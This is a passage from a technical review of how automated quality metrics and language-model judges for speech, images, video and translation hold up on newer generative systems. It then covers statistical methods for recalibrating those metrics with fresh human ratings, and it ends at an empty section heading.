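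Another approach is to train on several metrics at once, so that a system that exploits one scores worse on the others. Berdoz and colleagues combined DNSMOS, UTMOS and the share of words that a speech recogniser got right. Listeners preferred the result to the original system in 71% of direct comparisons, and its Elo rating rose from 1476 to 1571. Training on metrics seems to have improved the sound here, but the evidence is limited because 21 people made about ten comparisons each, spread over five versions of the system. Asonitis and colleagues used a similar combination for synthetic speech. It avoided the collapse, but listeners rated the result about the same as the original. In *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), training on DNSMOS alone raised the DNSMOS score to an implausible level, and adding two other measures eased the problem only after careful tuning of the weights.

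Combining metrics does not prevent their scores from being raised by altering the recordings directly. In *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026) altered the finished recordings from seven noise-removal systems in a public challenge to raise DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS and SCOREQ together. All four scores rose for every system, with NISQA's rising by more than a point. Distill-MOS, a predictor left out of the optimisation, moved by at most 0.03. Eleven listeners rated the altered recordings from two of the systems no higher than the unaltered versions. Yet the changes would have lifted the weakest of the seven systems from 13th to 6th on the challenge's leaderboard, high enough to qualify for its listening test.

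The combinations probably worked better in the other experiments because training there adjusted a speech generator, which can produce only a limited range of sounds, while Ochiai and colleagues could change every sample of a recording. They advise researchers not to evaluate a system with any predictor used to optimise it. They also advise challenge organisers to keep their ranking predictors secret and base final decisions on listening tests.

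## Automated graders of images, video and text

Developers of image, video and translation graders also fitted their programs to human ratings of older systems. Some tests on newer output are far larger than those in audio. An image collection from 2020 has more than a million human judgments, compared with nearly 19,000 in the combined audio collection from 2026.

### Upscaled images

Super-resolution (upscaling) software enlarges a small picture and fills in the missing detail. Older methods mostly produced blurred images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network is trained to produce images that a second network, trained to detect fakes, classifies as real. GANs can add sharp texture that looks real but differs from the actual scene.

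Gu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *PIPAL*, tested whether existing metrics could grade such pictures. They took 250 small images and made 116 damaged or restored versions of each, some of them with 19 GAN-based methods. People made 1.13 million choices between two versions, judging similarity to the original. These are some of the Spearman correlations between metrics and people on upscaled images:

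| Metric | Older methods | Networks trained for low pixel error | GANs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (pixel error) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| SSIM | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| IFC | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| LPIPS | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| PieAPP | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

Of the five metrics, IFC was the best at grading images from networks trained for low pixel error and one of the worst at grading images from GANs. LPIPS and PieAPP, which are neural networks trained on human judgments of similarity, lost less accuracy on GAN images. Their training data included pictures from restoration software as well as ordinary blur and noise, which may have helped.

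Developers who relied on PSNR would also have picked the wrong method. Of 12 upscalers, RCAN had the highest PSNR, at 25.2 decibels, and ESRGAN had the second lowest, at 22.5. But people preferred ESRGAN. Its Elo rating was 1534 compared with RCAN's 1455, so it would win about 61% of direct comparisons.

Gu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to misplaced texture. People hardly notice if a network draws dense texture slightly out of place, but most metrics need the output to line up with the reference picture. A version of FSIM had a correlation of 0.41 on GAN output and only 0.31 on pictures that the researchers had warped. Refitting the mapping would not fix this, just as it would not fix PEAQ's trouble with timing. When Gu and colleagues changed LPIPS to tolerate small shifts, its correlation on GAN output rose only from 0.486 to 0.514, so misplaced texture is probably not the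 main cause.

Many newer upscalers use diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in steps. *VQualA 2025 Challenge on Image Super-Resolution Generated Content Quality Assessment* (2025) points out that collections of rated pictures have not kept up with new upscalers, which limits the metrics that developers build from those collections.

Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues (2026), in *DISRQAD*, filled some of this gap. They collected at least 13 ratings for each of 14,000 upscaled pictures, 10,000 from ten diffusion methods and 4,000 from four other methods. Across 51 versions of existing metrics, the median Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.65 on the other methods and 0.27 on diffusion. Some examples are:

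| Metric | Compares with the original? | Other methods | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Align | no | 0.813 | 0.415 |
| TOPIQ-FR | yes | 0.811 | 0.397 |
| LPIPS | yes | 0.723 | 0.282 |
| PSNR | yes | 0.630 | 0.257 |
| MUSIQ | no | 0.605 | 0.273 |
| NIQE | no | 0.360 | −0.077 |

The raters in this test saw neither the original nor the small input picture, so a metric that uses the original could penalize false detail that they couldn't detect. That can't fully explain the drop in correlation, because Q-Align doesn't use the original and its correlation fell just as far. A narrower range of quality among the diffusion pictures might explain some of the drop.

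Results also vary widely between diffusion methods. Q-Align's correlation was 0.714 on pictures from PassionSR and 0.178 on pictures from DiT4SR, so a good result on one diffusion model is weak evidence of how well a metric will grade another.

Retraining the metrics on about a thousand rated pictures from another collection had mixed results. TOPIQ-FR's correlation rose from 0.397 to 0.436 on diffusion but fell from 0.811 to 0.694 on the older methods. LIQE got much worse on both. The best grader in the study, a small vision-language model that Kukuzei and colleagues adapted in two stages, reached 0.496 on diffusion, still well below what ordinary metrics achieve on the older methods.

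A metric that predicted these ratings perfectly would still not show whether the added detail is true. For *VHA* (2026), 200 people rated how much invented content they found in 540 upscaled pictures. Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.168 with scores from CLIP-IQA, a quality metric that works without the original. This kind of error needs a separate test, as it does when a speech codec cleanly replaces one word with another.

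### Two video tests from one laboratory

Older metrics don't always have trouble with neural codecs. *Evaluating Video Quality Metrics for Neural and Traditional Codecs using 4K/UHD-1 Videos* (Herb, Ramachandra Rao and colleagues, 2025) compared two conventional codecs, AV1 and VVC, with two neural ones, DCVC-FM and DCVC-RT. It used six clips, each coded at nine settings with each codec, for a total of 216 videos. Thirty people rated all the videos on a five-point scale, and 26 of them passed the screening.

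Since one panel rated both families in the same test, the study could detect a constant bias against either family. Herb and colleagues first rescaled each metric to the five-point scale. They then compared the gap between neural ($N$) and traditional ($T$) codecs in the metric's scores with the gap in the viewers' ratings:

$$\Delta = (\text{metric}_N - \text{metric}_T) - (\text{MOS}_N - \text{MOS}_T)$$

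A negative value means that the metric underrates neural codecs. The other columns are Pearson correlations with the ratings:

| Metric | AV1 | VVC | DCVC-FM | DCVC-RT | Average $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMAF | 0.902 | 0.883 | 0.885 | 0.877 | −0.03 |
| PSNR | 0.772 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.734 | −0.06 |
| FasterVQA (no reference) | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.826 | −0.01 |
| CVQA-NR (no reference) | 0.705 | 0.460 | 0.416 | 0.344 | +0.29 |

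Like PEAQ, VMAF combines hand-designed measurements using weights fitted to human ratings. It graded the neural codecs about as well as the conventional ones, and its bias of 0.03 points is too small to matter for most decisions. By contrast, PESQ and POLQA underrated neural codecs in the comparable test on speech.

CVQA-NR was the exception, overrating the neural codecs by up to 1.6 points at low quality. But it also did badly on VVC, so the cause is probably that it suits AV1 unusually well.

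VMAF's success probably depends on the type of neural codec. At low quality, the two DCVC codecs smooth away detail, a loss that older metrics already measure. Herb and colleagues mention a GAN-based codec whose developers found the usual metrics unreliable and called for new ones. The test also covers only six clips and two closely related neural codecs.

The same laboratory then tested systems that redraw the picture. Herb, Göring and colleagues (2026), in *How Accurate are Video Quality Models for Diffusion-Based Video Super-Resolution?*, ran 36 low-resolution videos through six upscalers, four of them based on diffusion. They used clips from the same collection, the same model of monitor and the same rating scale, and kept the ratings of 28 viewers. These are the average Spearman correlations among versions of the same clip in the two tests:

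| Metric | Codecs | Upscalers |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.953 | 0.507 |
| VMAF | 0.940 | 0.637 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.762 |
| LPIPS | 0.920 | 0.881 |
| FasterVQA (no reference) | 0.882 | 0.683 |

PSNR went from the best of these metrics to the worst. VMAF's typical error within a clip rose from 0.25 points to 0.73. A narrower range of quality should have lowered every metric's correlation, but the correlation for LPIPS fell very little, so the range is unlikely to be the main reason for the declines.

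Much of VMAF's error came from one commercial upscaler, Starlight Mini, which shifts parts of the picture slightly. Viewers could not notice the shift without the original beside it, but it lowers the score from a metric that compares the two pictures. Most of the metrics also overrated SCST, an upscaler that makes pictures too sharp. This second error is more worrying for a developer, because it rewards a fault that viewers dislike.

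Metrics fitted to compression had trouble with video upscaling even before upscalers used diffusion. Herb and colleagues cite an earlier test of upscalers without diffusion, in which every metric's Spearman correlation was below 0.68, compared with 0.84 on compressed versions of the same clips.

### Translation metrics in an unfamiliar field

Translation research has gone further in finding which part of a grader fails. COMET, a widely used metric, starts with a language model that turns the source text, the translation and a human reference translation into lists of numbers. A small network then converts these into a score. COMET's training data are human ratings from the yearly competitions of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which often reuse the same kinds of text, such as news.

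Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, tested COMET and other metrics on biomedical text. Linguists with medical experience marked the errors in translations from 21 systems, covering 11 language pairs and about 25,000 passages. The table gives Kendall correlations with their judgments and with those from WMT:

| Metric | Fitted to translation ratings? | WMT text | Biomedical text |
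|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared words) | no | 0.134 | 0.213 |
| chrF (shared characters) | no | 0.151 | 0.192 |
| BERTScore (similar embeddings) | no | 0.216 | 0.227 |
| COMET, 2021 version | yes | 0.328 | 0.249 |
| BLEURT | yes | 0.214 | 0.100 |

Some sets of translations can be harder to rank than others, so Zouhar and colleagues measured each metric's lead over the average of three simple word- and character-matching metrics. COMET's lead fell from 0.186 on WMT text to 0.081 on biomedical text, while BERTScore's fell only from 0.074 to 0.059. This method assumes that the simple metrics work equally well in any field, which is doubtful because BLEU's correlation rose on biomedical text while that of TER, another of the three, fell from 0.140 to 0.100. But the fitted metrics' correlations also fell, so the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the baseline.

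To find the cause, Zouhar and colleagues trained COMET's underlying language model further on biomedical text. This improved BERTScore, which uses the same language model without fitting it to ratings, but it didn't improve COMET. Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings to COMET's training raised its correlation from 0.287 to 0.313. The weakness was therefore in the mapping COMET had learned from human ratings, as in the experiments that refitted PEAQ's mapping.

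COMET lost much of its advantage, but another version of it still had the highest correlation of any metric on the biomedical text (0.284), despite its poor fit to the field.

When a metric relies on a language model, that model can be the weak part in languages with little text to learn from. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) reports such a case for Fongbe, a West African language. Average human scores for three translation systems ranged from 1.03 to 2.20, but BERTScore gave all three between 0.832 and 0.884. BLEU, which needs no language model, put them in the same order as the human scores. Three systems are very few, but BERTScore's narrow range is a warning sign, because new weights can't restore differences that a metric's front end, here the language model, has failed to measure.

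### Language models as judges

Many developers now grade text by describing the task in a prompt to a general language model. The usual check is to compare the model's verdicts with human ones. The same check applies to reward models when they pick the better of two answers.

WMT's 2025 competition compared such judges with older metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 48 graders, with about 20 translation systems in each language pair. The first column of figures below gives the share of system pairs that a grader ranked in the same order as people did. The second gives the share of pairs of translations of the same passage on which it agreed with people, including ties. Both are averages over 14 language pairs.

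| Grader | How it works | Systems | Single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted language model | 0.839 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | Prompted language model | 0.507 | 0.274 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares embeddings with a reference | 0.795 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Counts characters shared with a reference | 0.783 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Fitted to human ratings | 0.701 | 0.539 |
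| Sentinel-cand | Fitted to human ratings, without the source text | 0.573 | 0.494 |

GPT-4.1 was the best grader for choosing between systems but did worse than a count of shared characters on single translations. It did no better there than Sentinel-cand, the organisers' control, which can't check whether a translation is correct because it receives neither the source text nor a reference. Averaging over many passages cancels much of a grader's random error, so GPT-4.1 could be good for picking a translation system but poor for deciding which individual translations need correcting. Language models may also tend to give round scores, which would leave many translations tied when people saw a difference. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

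Mistral 7B received the same prompt as GPT-4.1, but its ranking of systems was close to chance. One judge's agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of another's.

COMET-22 also did worse than the much simpler chrF, which surprised the organisers. They had chosen difficult source texts, with longer passages and more languages than before, and they say the result needs further analysis. Part of the reason is that some translation systems had been tuned to raise metric scores. Without those systems, a related measure of COMET-22's accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's hardly changed.

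Two graders whose scores are correlated in one language can have unrelated scores in another. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the scores of a judge based on GPT-4.1 had a correlation of 0.573 with those of xCOMET, a fitted metric, on translations from Czech to Ukrainian. The correlation was −0.008 on translations from English to Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, and the organisers used a version of chrF for Bhojpuri instead. Comparing graders this way requires no human ratings. Two graders that disagree this much can't both be right, although two that agree could share the same errors.

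#### Answers from newer models

A judge's agreement rate depends on which answers are in the test. A hypothetical judge that is right on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones would have an accuracy of 88% if 80% of the pairs were easy, but 67% if only 20% were. Better language models may produce more hard pairs, because their wrong answers are more convincing. This input shift can make a published agreement rate too high.

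Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether newer answers cause more trouble than this. They trained judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to olympiad mathematics problems with known solutions. Both answers came from the same model, so the judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so independent random guesses would score 25%.

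Singh and colleagues trained each of three language models as a judge with three methods, using answers from older models. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single try, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%. All nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers.

Out-of-date training caused some of that drop, though harder pairs may also have contributed. When Singh and colleagues trained judges on the newer models' answers instead, accuracy on the same test pairs rose in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. A second set of questions, covering law, medicine and other subjects, showed the same pattern with smaller changes.

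Judges trained on newer answers, by contrast, graded the older models' answers about as well as judges trained on those older answers. A developer who can train only one judge should therefore use recent answers. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions absent from their training, even when the answers came from models whose answers they had been trained on.

These judges were fairly small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to a large general model working from a prompt. Language models also tend to favour their own answers and often have trouble judging whether those answers are correct, so Singh and colleagues never let a judge grade answers from the model it was built on. The study therefore doesn't measure this error, which depends on the system being graded. In ordinary use, a judge may well share a base model with the system it grades, and testing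 the judge on other models' answers would not reveal the resulting bias.

That overlap occurred in WMT's competition, where a University of Amsterdam team entered one model as both a translation system and a grader, so it scored its own translations. Its rankings matched people's for 46.8% of pairs of systems, slightly worse than chance. Bias towards its own translations could explain only some of the errors, because most pairs didn't include them.

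### Where the comparison with PEAQ breaks down

Like PEAQ, all these graders need to be checked against human ratings. The check uses a limited collection of material, so it provides evidence only about similar material. Even a prompted judge with no fitted weights needs this check, because its developers have to choose a model and a prompt.

However, the original is a firmer standard for sound in PEAQ's listening test, where any audible change counts as a fault, than it is for pictures. Kukuzei and colleagues give an example of an upscaled picture that people found better than the original. In the 2026 video test, several upscalers working from uncompressed video matched or exceeded the ratings of the original 4K clips. A metric that treats the original as the best possible result can't score an upscaled version above it.

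Text has even less of a fixed standard, because a passage can have many good translations. The reference translation can also be poor. Zouhar and colleagues commissioned new references for their test because the existing ones came from research papers and might have been written by non-native writers or even translation software. An open question to a chatbot may have no reference at all.

Text graders also have no equivalent of PESQ's tables of validated and unvalidated uses. The biomedical results contradict the 2022 statement by WMT's organisers that fitted metrics are "not only better, but also robust to different domains". An outsider could not easily write such a table for a commercial language model. GEMBA, which prompts such a model to grade text, had a correlation of 0.280 on WMT text and 0.159 on biomedical text. Zouhar and colleagues could not tell whether the model's training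 data explained the gap, because the developer had not published it.

Unlike PEAQ, a prompted judge lets a user explain in a sentence what the material is for and which changes count as improvements. This matters more as graders take on broader tasks, and WMT (2026) made judging a translation in its context a main focus of its next competition.

The same flexibility makes a judge harder to validate. A new prompt can change what the scores mean, so an agreement rate measured with one prompt may not apply to another. With PEAQ, users at least know that the formula is the same as in the original tests.

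Human ratings are also a less reliable standard for text than for codec noise. A distortion that listeners can't hear doesn't harm sound quality, so ratings that don't penalize it are correct, but a wrong step in a proof or a wrong dose in a medical translation is still an error if readers miss it. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with known answers, but most writing can't be checked that way.

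Adding raters helps when people disagree at random. WMT collected two independent ratings of each translation in most language pairs, partly to measure such disagreement. Zouhar and colleagues found that training COMET was unstable until they put each rater's scores on a common scale, because raters differed so much. Neither adding raters nor rescaling their scores helps with an error that every rater overlooks. A grader fitted to those ratings can learn to overlook the error too, which raises its measured agreement with people.

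## When a calibration can transfer, and how fresh human ratings can repair it

Some mappings fitted to old ratings have worked on new material, as VMAF's did on neural video codecs, and others have failed, as PEAQ's did on neural speech codecs. Statistical theory provides conditions under which a mapping should transfer and methods for repairing one that doesn't. Some of these methods need only a few dozen new ratings.

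### The conditions for transfer

Let $X$ be a metric's measurements of a recording, such as PEAQ's 11 MOVs, and $Y$ the listeners' rating. Recordings with the same measurements can still get different ratings, so the best prediction from $X$ alone is their average, written $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. A mapping fitted to old ratings estimates this average for the old material. The same average is right for new material if

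$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[Y \mid X=x] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[Y \mid X=x] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \operatorname{supp}(\text{new}) \subseteq \operatorname{supp}(\text{old})$$

The equation rules out a relation shift. The support, $\operatorname{supp}$, is the set of measurements that can occur in a body of material, so new recordings can have only combinations of measurements that could also occur in the old material. In the lecture slides *Advanced Machine Learning*, Mohri also assumes an unchanged relation for learning from a biased sample.

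Practical guidance states these conditions less formally. ITU (2004) limits its accuracy estimates for video metrics to uses "similar to and within the scope of" the rated collection. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) advises researchers to choose a predictor trained on speech similar to the speech they are evaluating, and to justify using it. It also asks them to call the result "predicted MOS", because no listener gave that score.

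Overlap is hard to achieve. Even if each of PEAQ's 11 measurements could only be low or high, there would be $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ combinations, and PEAQ's training set had only 610 recordings. Many combinations may never occur in real audio, but a new kind of codec could easily produce some that the training set lacked. We can't use the old ratings to confirm that the mapping is right for those combinations.

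### Reweighting old ratings

When the relation is unchanged and the old and new material overlap, engineers can adapt to an input shift without any new ratings. Importance weighting gives each old recording a weight equal to how much more common its measurements are in the new material:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Imagine that 90% of 610 old recordings have light distortion and 10% have heavy distortion, but that the new material is 30% light and 70% heavy. Each light recording then gets a weight of 0.3/0.9, or one third, and each heavy one gets 0.7/0.1, or 7. If a metric's squared error averages 0.1 on light distortion and 0.5 on heavy, its average over the old collection is 0.14. The weighted average is

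$$0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 7 \times 0.5 = 0.38$$

which is correct for the new mix. Engineers can also refit the mapping with these weights, so that it fits best where most of the new recordings lie. This helps mappings that are too simple to follow the true relation everywhere. A mapping that already matched the average rating at every $x$ would gain nothing.

Weighting makes the old ratings less informative, because the result depends heavily on the few recordings with large weights. A common estimate of the equivalent number of equally weighted recordings is

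$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In this example it gives 122, so four fifths of the information in the 610 recordings is gone.

The method fails without overlap. If the old collection had no heavy distortion, $p_{\text{old}}$ would be zero for those sounds, and calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. A program that calculates weights only for recordings in the old collection would never attempt that division. It would return 0.1, the error on light distortion, with no warning that this leaves out 70% of the new material. Weighting also can't repair a relation shift, because the old ratings are wrong for the new sounds whatever their weights.

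### A limit on the error for new material

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a fitted rule can do on new material, without assuming that the relation is unchanged. Their result covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether listeners would find a recording acceptable. If $\varepsilon(h)$ is the share of recordings on which mapping $h$ makes the wrong decision, then

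$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(\text{old}, \text{new}) + \lambda$$

plus an allowance for estimating $d$ from a limited sample.

The term $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ measures how much the two sets of measurements differ, counting only differences that affect mappings of this type. Any two such mappings disagree on some share of the old recordings and some share of the new ones, and $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is the largest possible gap between those shares. Estimating it requires no human ratings. A simpler version of the distance can be estimated by training a classifier to tell old recordings from new ones. If the best classifier misclassifies 20% of each group, the distance is $2 \times (1 - 0.2 - 0.2) = 1.2$. The distance ranges from 0, when the classifier can only guess, to 2, when it makes no mistakes.

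The last term is the combined error of the best single mapping for both kinds of material:

$$\lambda = \min_{h'}\left[\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h') + \varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h')\right]$$

If an old codec's hiss and a neural codec's new texture give the same measurements but listeners accept only the texture, no mapping can be right about both, and $\lambda$ is large. For example, an engineer might find an error of 10% on the old material and a $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ of 5%. If $\lambda$ is 4%, the error on the new material is at most 19%. If $\lambda$ is 60%, the limit is a useless 75%. Calculating $\lambda$ requires ratings of the new material, so the engineer can't tell from unrated recordings which case applies.

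*Lecture 2*, a set of course slides by Tian (2024), gives a related limit with a separate term for each kind of shift. The input-shift term depends only on how the measurements are distributed, while the relation-shift term is the average gap between the old and new relations.

These limits are worst cases, and a metric can do much better. If a classifier can always recognise a neural codec from its measurements, $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ will usually be close to 1 and the limit close to or above 100%. The metric may still work on that codec, but the limit is then too loose to give a useful guarantee.

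### Why the new recordings need ratings

Suppose two new codecs produce outputs with exactly the same distribution of measurements, but listeners rate one codec as the old mapping predicts and the other a full point higher. Any check based only on measurements would give the same result for both codecs, so it would be wrong about one of them, no matter how many unrated outputs it used.

This can happen because $X$ leaves out much of what people hear. Let $u$ be the kind of sound behind a given set of measurements. The average rating is then

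$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x,u]\;P(u \mid x)$$

Suppose that among recordings with the same measurements $x$, hisses get an average rating of 2.5 and regenerated textures get 4.0. If 95% of these recordings are hisses in the old material, their average rating is 2.58. If only 10% are hisses in the new material, the average there is 3.85. A mapping fitted to the old material would predict ratings about 1.3 points too low for the new material, even though listeners rate each kind of sound the same as before.

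Whether a change counts as a relation shift therefore depends on what the metric measures. If the metric had an extra measurement that separated hiss from texture, this example would become an ordinary input shift. Delgado and Herre's proposed speech detector for PEAQ would similarly separate speech from music, since in their tests the loudness of added sound followed ratings much better for speech than for music. But an extra measurement helps only if the rated collection contains enough of both kinds of sound to show how people rate each.

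### Fitting a new curve

The most direct repair is to collect new ratings and refit the mapping to them. The simplest version adds a constant to every score, and the most ambitious replaces the whole mapping. ITU's *Methods, metrics and procedures for statistical evaluation, qualification and comparison* (2020), known as P.1401, takes a middle course by fitting a curve from the metric's finished score to the ratings. The organisers of the *ConferencingSpeech 2022 Challenge* (2022) used a cubic,

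$$y' = a + bs + cs^2 + ds^3$$

where $s$ is the metric's score. They chose $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ to minimise the root-mean-square error, on the condition that the curve always rises, and fitted a separate curve for each test set. *Full-Reference Speech Quality Estimation with Attentional Siamese Neural Networks* (2021) gives the reason for using such a curve, which is to remove offsets and other differences between listening tests without changing the order of the scores.

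P.1401 also includes a version of root-mean-square error that allows for uncertainty in the ratings. It counts only the part of each error that falls outside the confidence interval around the listeners' average rating. If the metric misses by 0.5 points and the interval is ±0.3, the error counts as 0.2. The procedure also covers how often a metric makes large errors and whether the difference between two metrics is statistically significant.

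ITU designed P.1401 for comparing metrics, so its results may not show how well a metric will do on unrated material. The curve is fitted to the same ratings that are then used to measure the error. An engineer with no ratings of the new material can't fit the curve to it, so the error could be much larger. *Language Barriers* (2025) applied such a curve to NISQA, which was trained on English, and still found typical errors of 0.57 points for Mandarin and 0.63 for Swedish. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, so it can also fit chance variation when a listening test covers only a few systems, perhaps six codecs.

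A curve that always rises can't correct a bias between families of codecs either. In the invented example at the start, a metric scored every neural codec half a point too low and so ranked Conventional C above Neural C. Any single rising curve would keep that order. Separate curves for the two families would correct the bias, provided the same panel had rated both.

Replacing the whole mapping can correct more kinds of error, but it needs more ratings and can go wrong, as it did when Delgado and Herre's new network predicted some tests less well than PEAQ's original one. Ben-David and colleagues analysed a compromise that uses old and new ratings together. It minimises

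$$\alpha\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. For any mapping, this mixture differs from the error on new material by at most

$$(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda\right)$$

If $\tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda$ is 0.3, an $\alpha$ of 0.9 keeps the difference within 0.03. Raising $\alpha$ further reduces the bias from outdated ratings but makes the result depend more on a few new ones. Ben-David and colleagues showed that the best choice of $\alpha$ gives a guarantee at least as strong as the one from using the new ratings alone.

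### Correcting an average with 50 ratings

Engineers often only need to know how good a system is on average. That takes far fewer ratings than fitting a new mapping, because the ratings are only used to estimate the average difference between the metric's scores and listeners' scores.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to do this. The engineer runs the metric on $N$ unrated outputs and on $n$ other outputs that listeners also rate. With $f$ as the metric's score, the estimate of the listeners' average is

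$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i) - y_i\right)$$

The first sum is the metric's average over the unrated outputs, and the second is its average error on the rated ones. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator". Its 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{f-Y}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}}$$

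where $\sigma_{f-Y}$ is the standard deviation of the gap between metric and listeners, and $\sigma_f$ that of the metric's scores.

Suppose a metric's scores average 3.9 over 1,000 outputs of a new codec, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On 50 more outputs, picked at random, listeners' ratings average 0.4 points below the metric's scores, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.8. The corrected average is $3.9 - 0.4 = 3.5$, with a margin of

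$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8^2}{50} + \frac{0.5^2}{1000}} \approx 0.22$$

The metric's own average has a margin of only 0.03, but that margin covers only sampling error, not the metric's bias. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, the average of the 50 ratings alone would have a margin of 0.28. Reaching 0.22 without the metric would take about 77 ratings, so using the metric saves about 27.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 50 human ratings. Scoring a million more outputs with the metric would still leave a margin of error of 0.22. To reduce the margin to 0.10 with the original 1,000 outputs, the engineer would need about 272 ratings, compared with 384 without the metric.

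The method does not require the metric to be unbiased or to have been fitted to similar material. If the metric is too high by the same amount on every output, the gap does not vary, and a handful of ratings corrects it almost perfectly. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on problems outside audio. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, for example, they needed 189 human labels with an image classifier and 449 without it. The reduction was smaller in a test on gene activity, which needed 764 measurements instead of 900.

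### Metrics that follow ratings poorly

A metric whose scores correlate only weakly with the ratings can make this estimate less precise, because subtracting its scores adds more random variation than it removes. The standard deviations in the example give a correlation of 0.61 between the metric's scores and the listeners' ratings. If the correlation were 0.2, the 50 ratings and 1,000 metric scores together would give an estimate only as precise as one from 47 ratings alone.

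Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by multiplying the metric's scores by a weight $k$ wherever they occur in the formula. At $k = 1$ the formula is the original one, and at $k = 0$ it ignores the metric. The best weight for an average is

$$k = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y, f)}{(1 + n/N)\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

At a correlation of 0.2, the covariance is $0.2 \times 1.0 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, and $k$ is $0.1/(1.05 \times 0.25) \approx 0.38$. The data are then worth 52 ratings. The table gives the same calculation for other correlations:

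| Correlation with listeners | Value with a weight of 1 | Best weight | Value with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 ratings | 0 | 50 ratings |
| 0.2 | 47 ratings | 0.38 | 52 ratings |
| 0.61 | 77 ratings | 1.16 | 77 ratings |
| 0.9 | 138 ratings | 1.71 | 219 ratings |

The best weight never does worse than the ratings alone, but the engineer has to estimate it from the same small set of ratings, so the guarantee is only approximate.

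When there are many unrated outputs, using the metric reduces the number of human ratings needed by a share roughly equal to the square of its correlation with those ratings. A correlation of 0.6 reduces the number by about 36%, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by about 81%. However, most published correlations for neural codecs pool several systems. When estimating one codec's average rating, the reduction depends on the correlation within that codec's own outputs, which is usually lower.

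The formula also assumes that the metric was fixed before the new ratings came in. If an engineer uses the same 50 ratings to refit the mapping and then to measure its error, the error will look too small. Setting some ratings aside to measure the error avoids this but leaves fewer ratings for each step. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) instead divide the ratings into groups and measure the error on each group using a model fitted to the other groups. In their experiments, this gave consistently more precise results than a single split.

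### Comparing two systems

Choosing between two systems requires estimating the difference between their average ratings. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) applied the tuned method to this difference using six collections of rated translations from WMT. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 passages with human ratings and 800 without, then compared the resulting estimates with the difference in the full collection.

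The 95% intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a language-model judge, contained the true difference about 30% of the time. After correction with human ratings, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals based on the ratings alone. Even BLEU, a simple word-matching metric, narrowed the intervals somewhat, though MetricX, a neural metric, narrowed them much more.

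Both systems should process the same inputs, because a hard sentence then tends to lower both scores, and most of that effect cancels in the difference between them. Rating different passages for each system increased the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the collection.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi also rank metrics by how many ratings they save, using the squared correlation between metric and human score differences on the same passages. This ranking differs a lot from rankings based on how well metrics order whole systems, so a metric can be good at picking the best system but save few ratings, or the reverse. A metric whose scores fall as quality rises can also save ratings, because the weight $k$ is then negative.

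With few ratings, the usual formulas can understate uncertainty. In simulations with occasional extreme values, the standard test too often found a difference when there was none. Gao, Sicilia and Shi offer a permutation test as a safer choice. It compares the observed difference with those produced by randomly flipping the signs of the data, but it assumes that the data are symmetric around their average.

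### Correcting language-model judges

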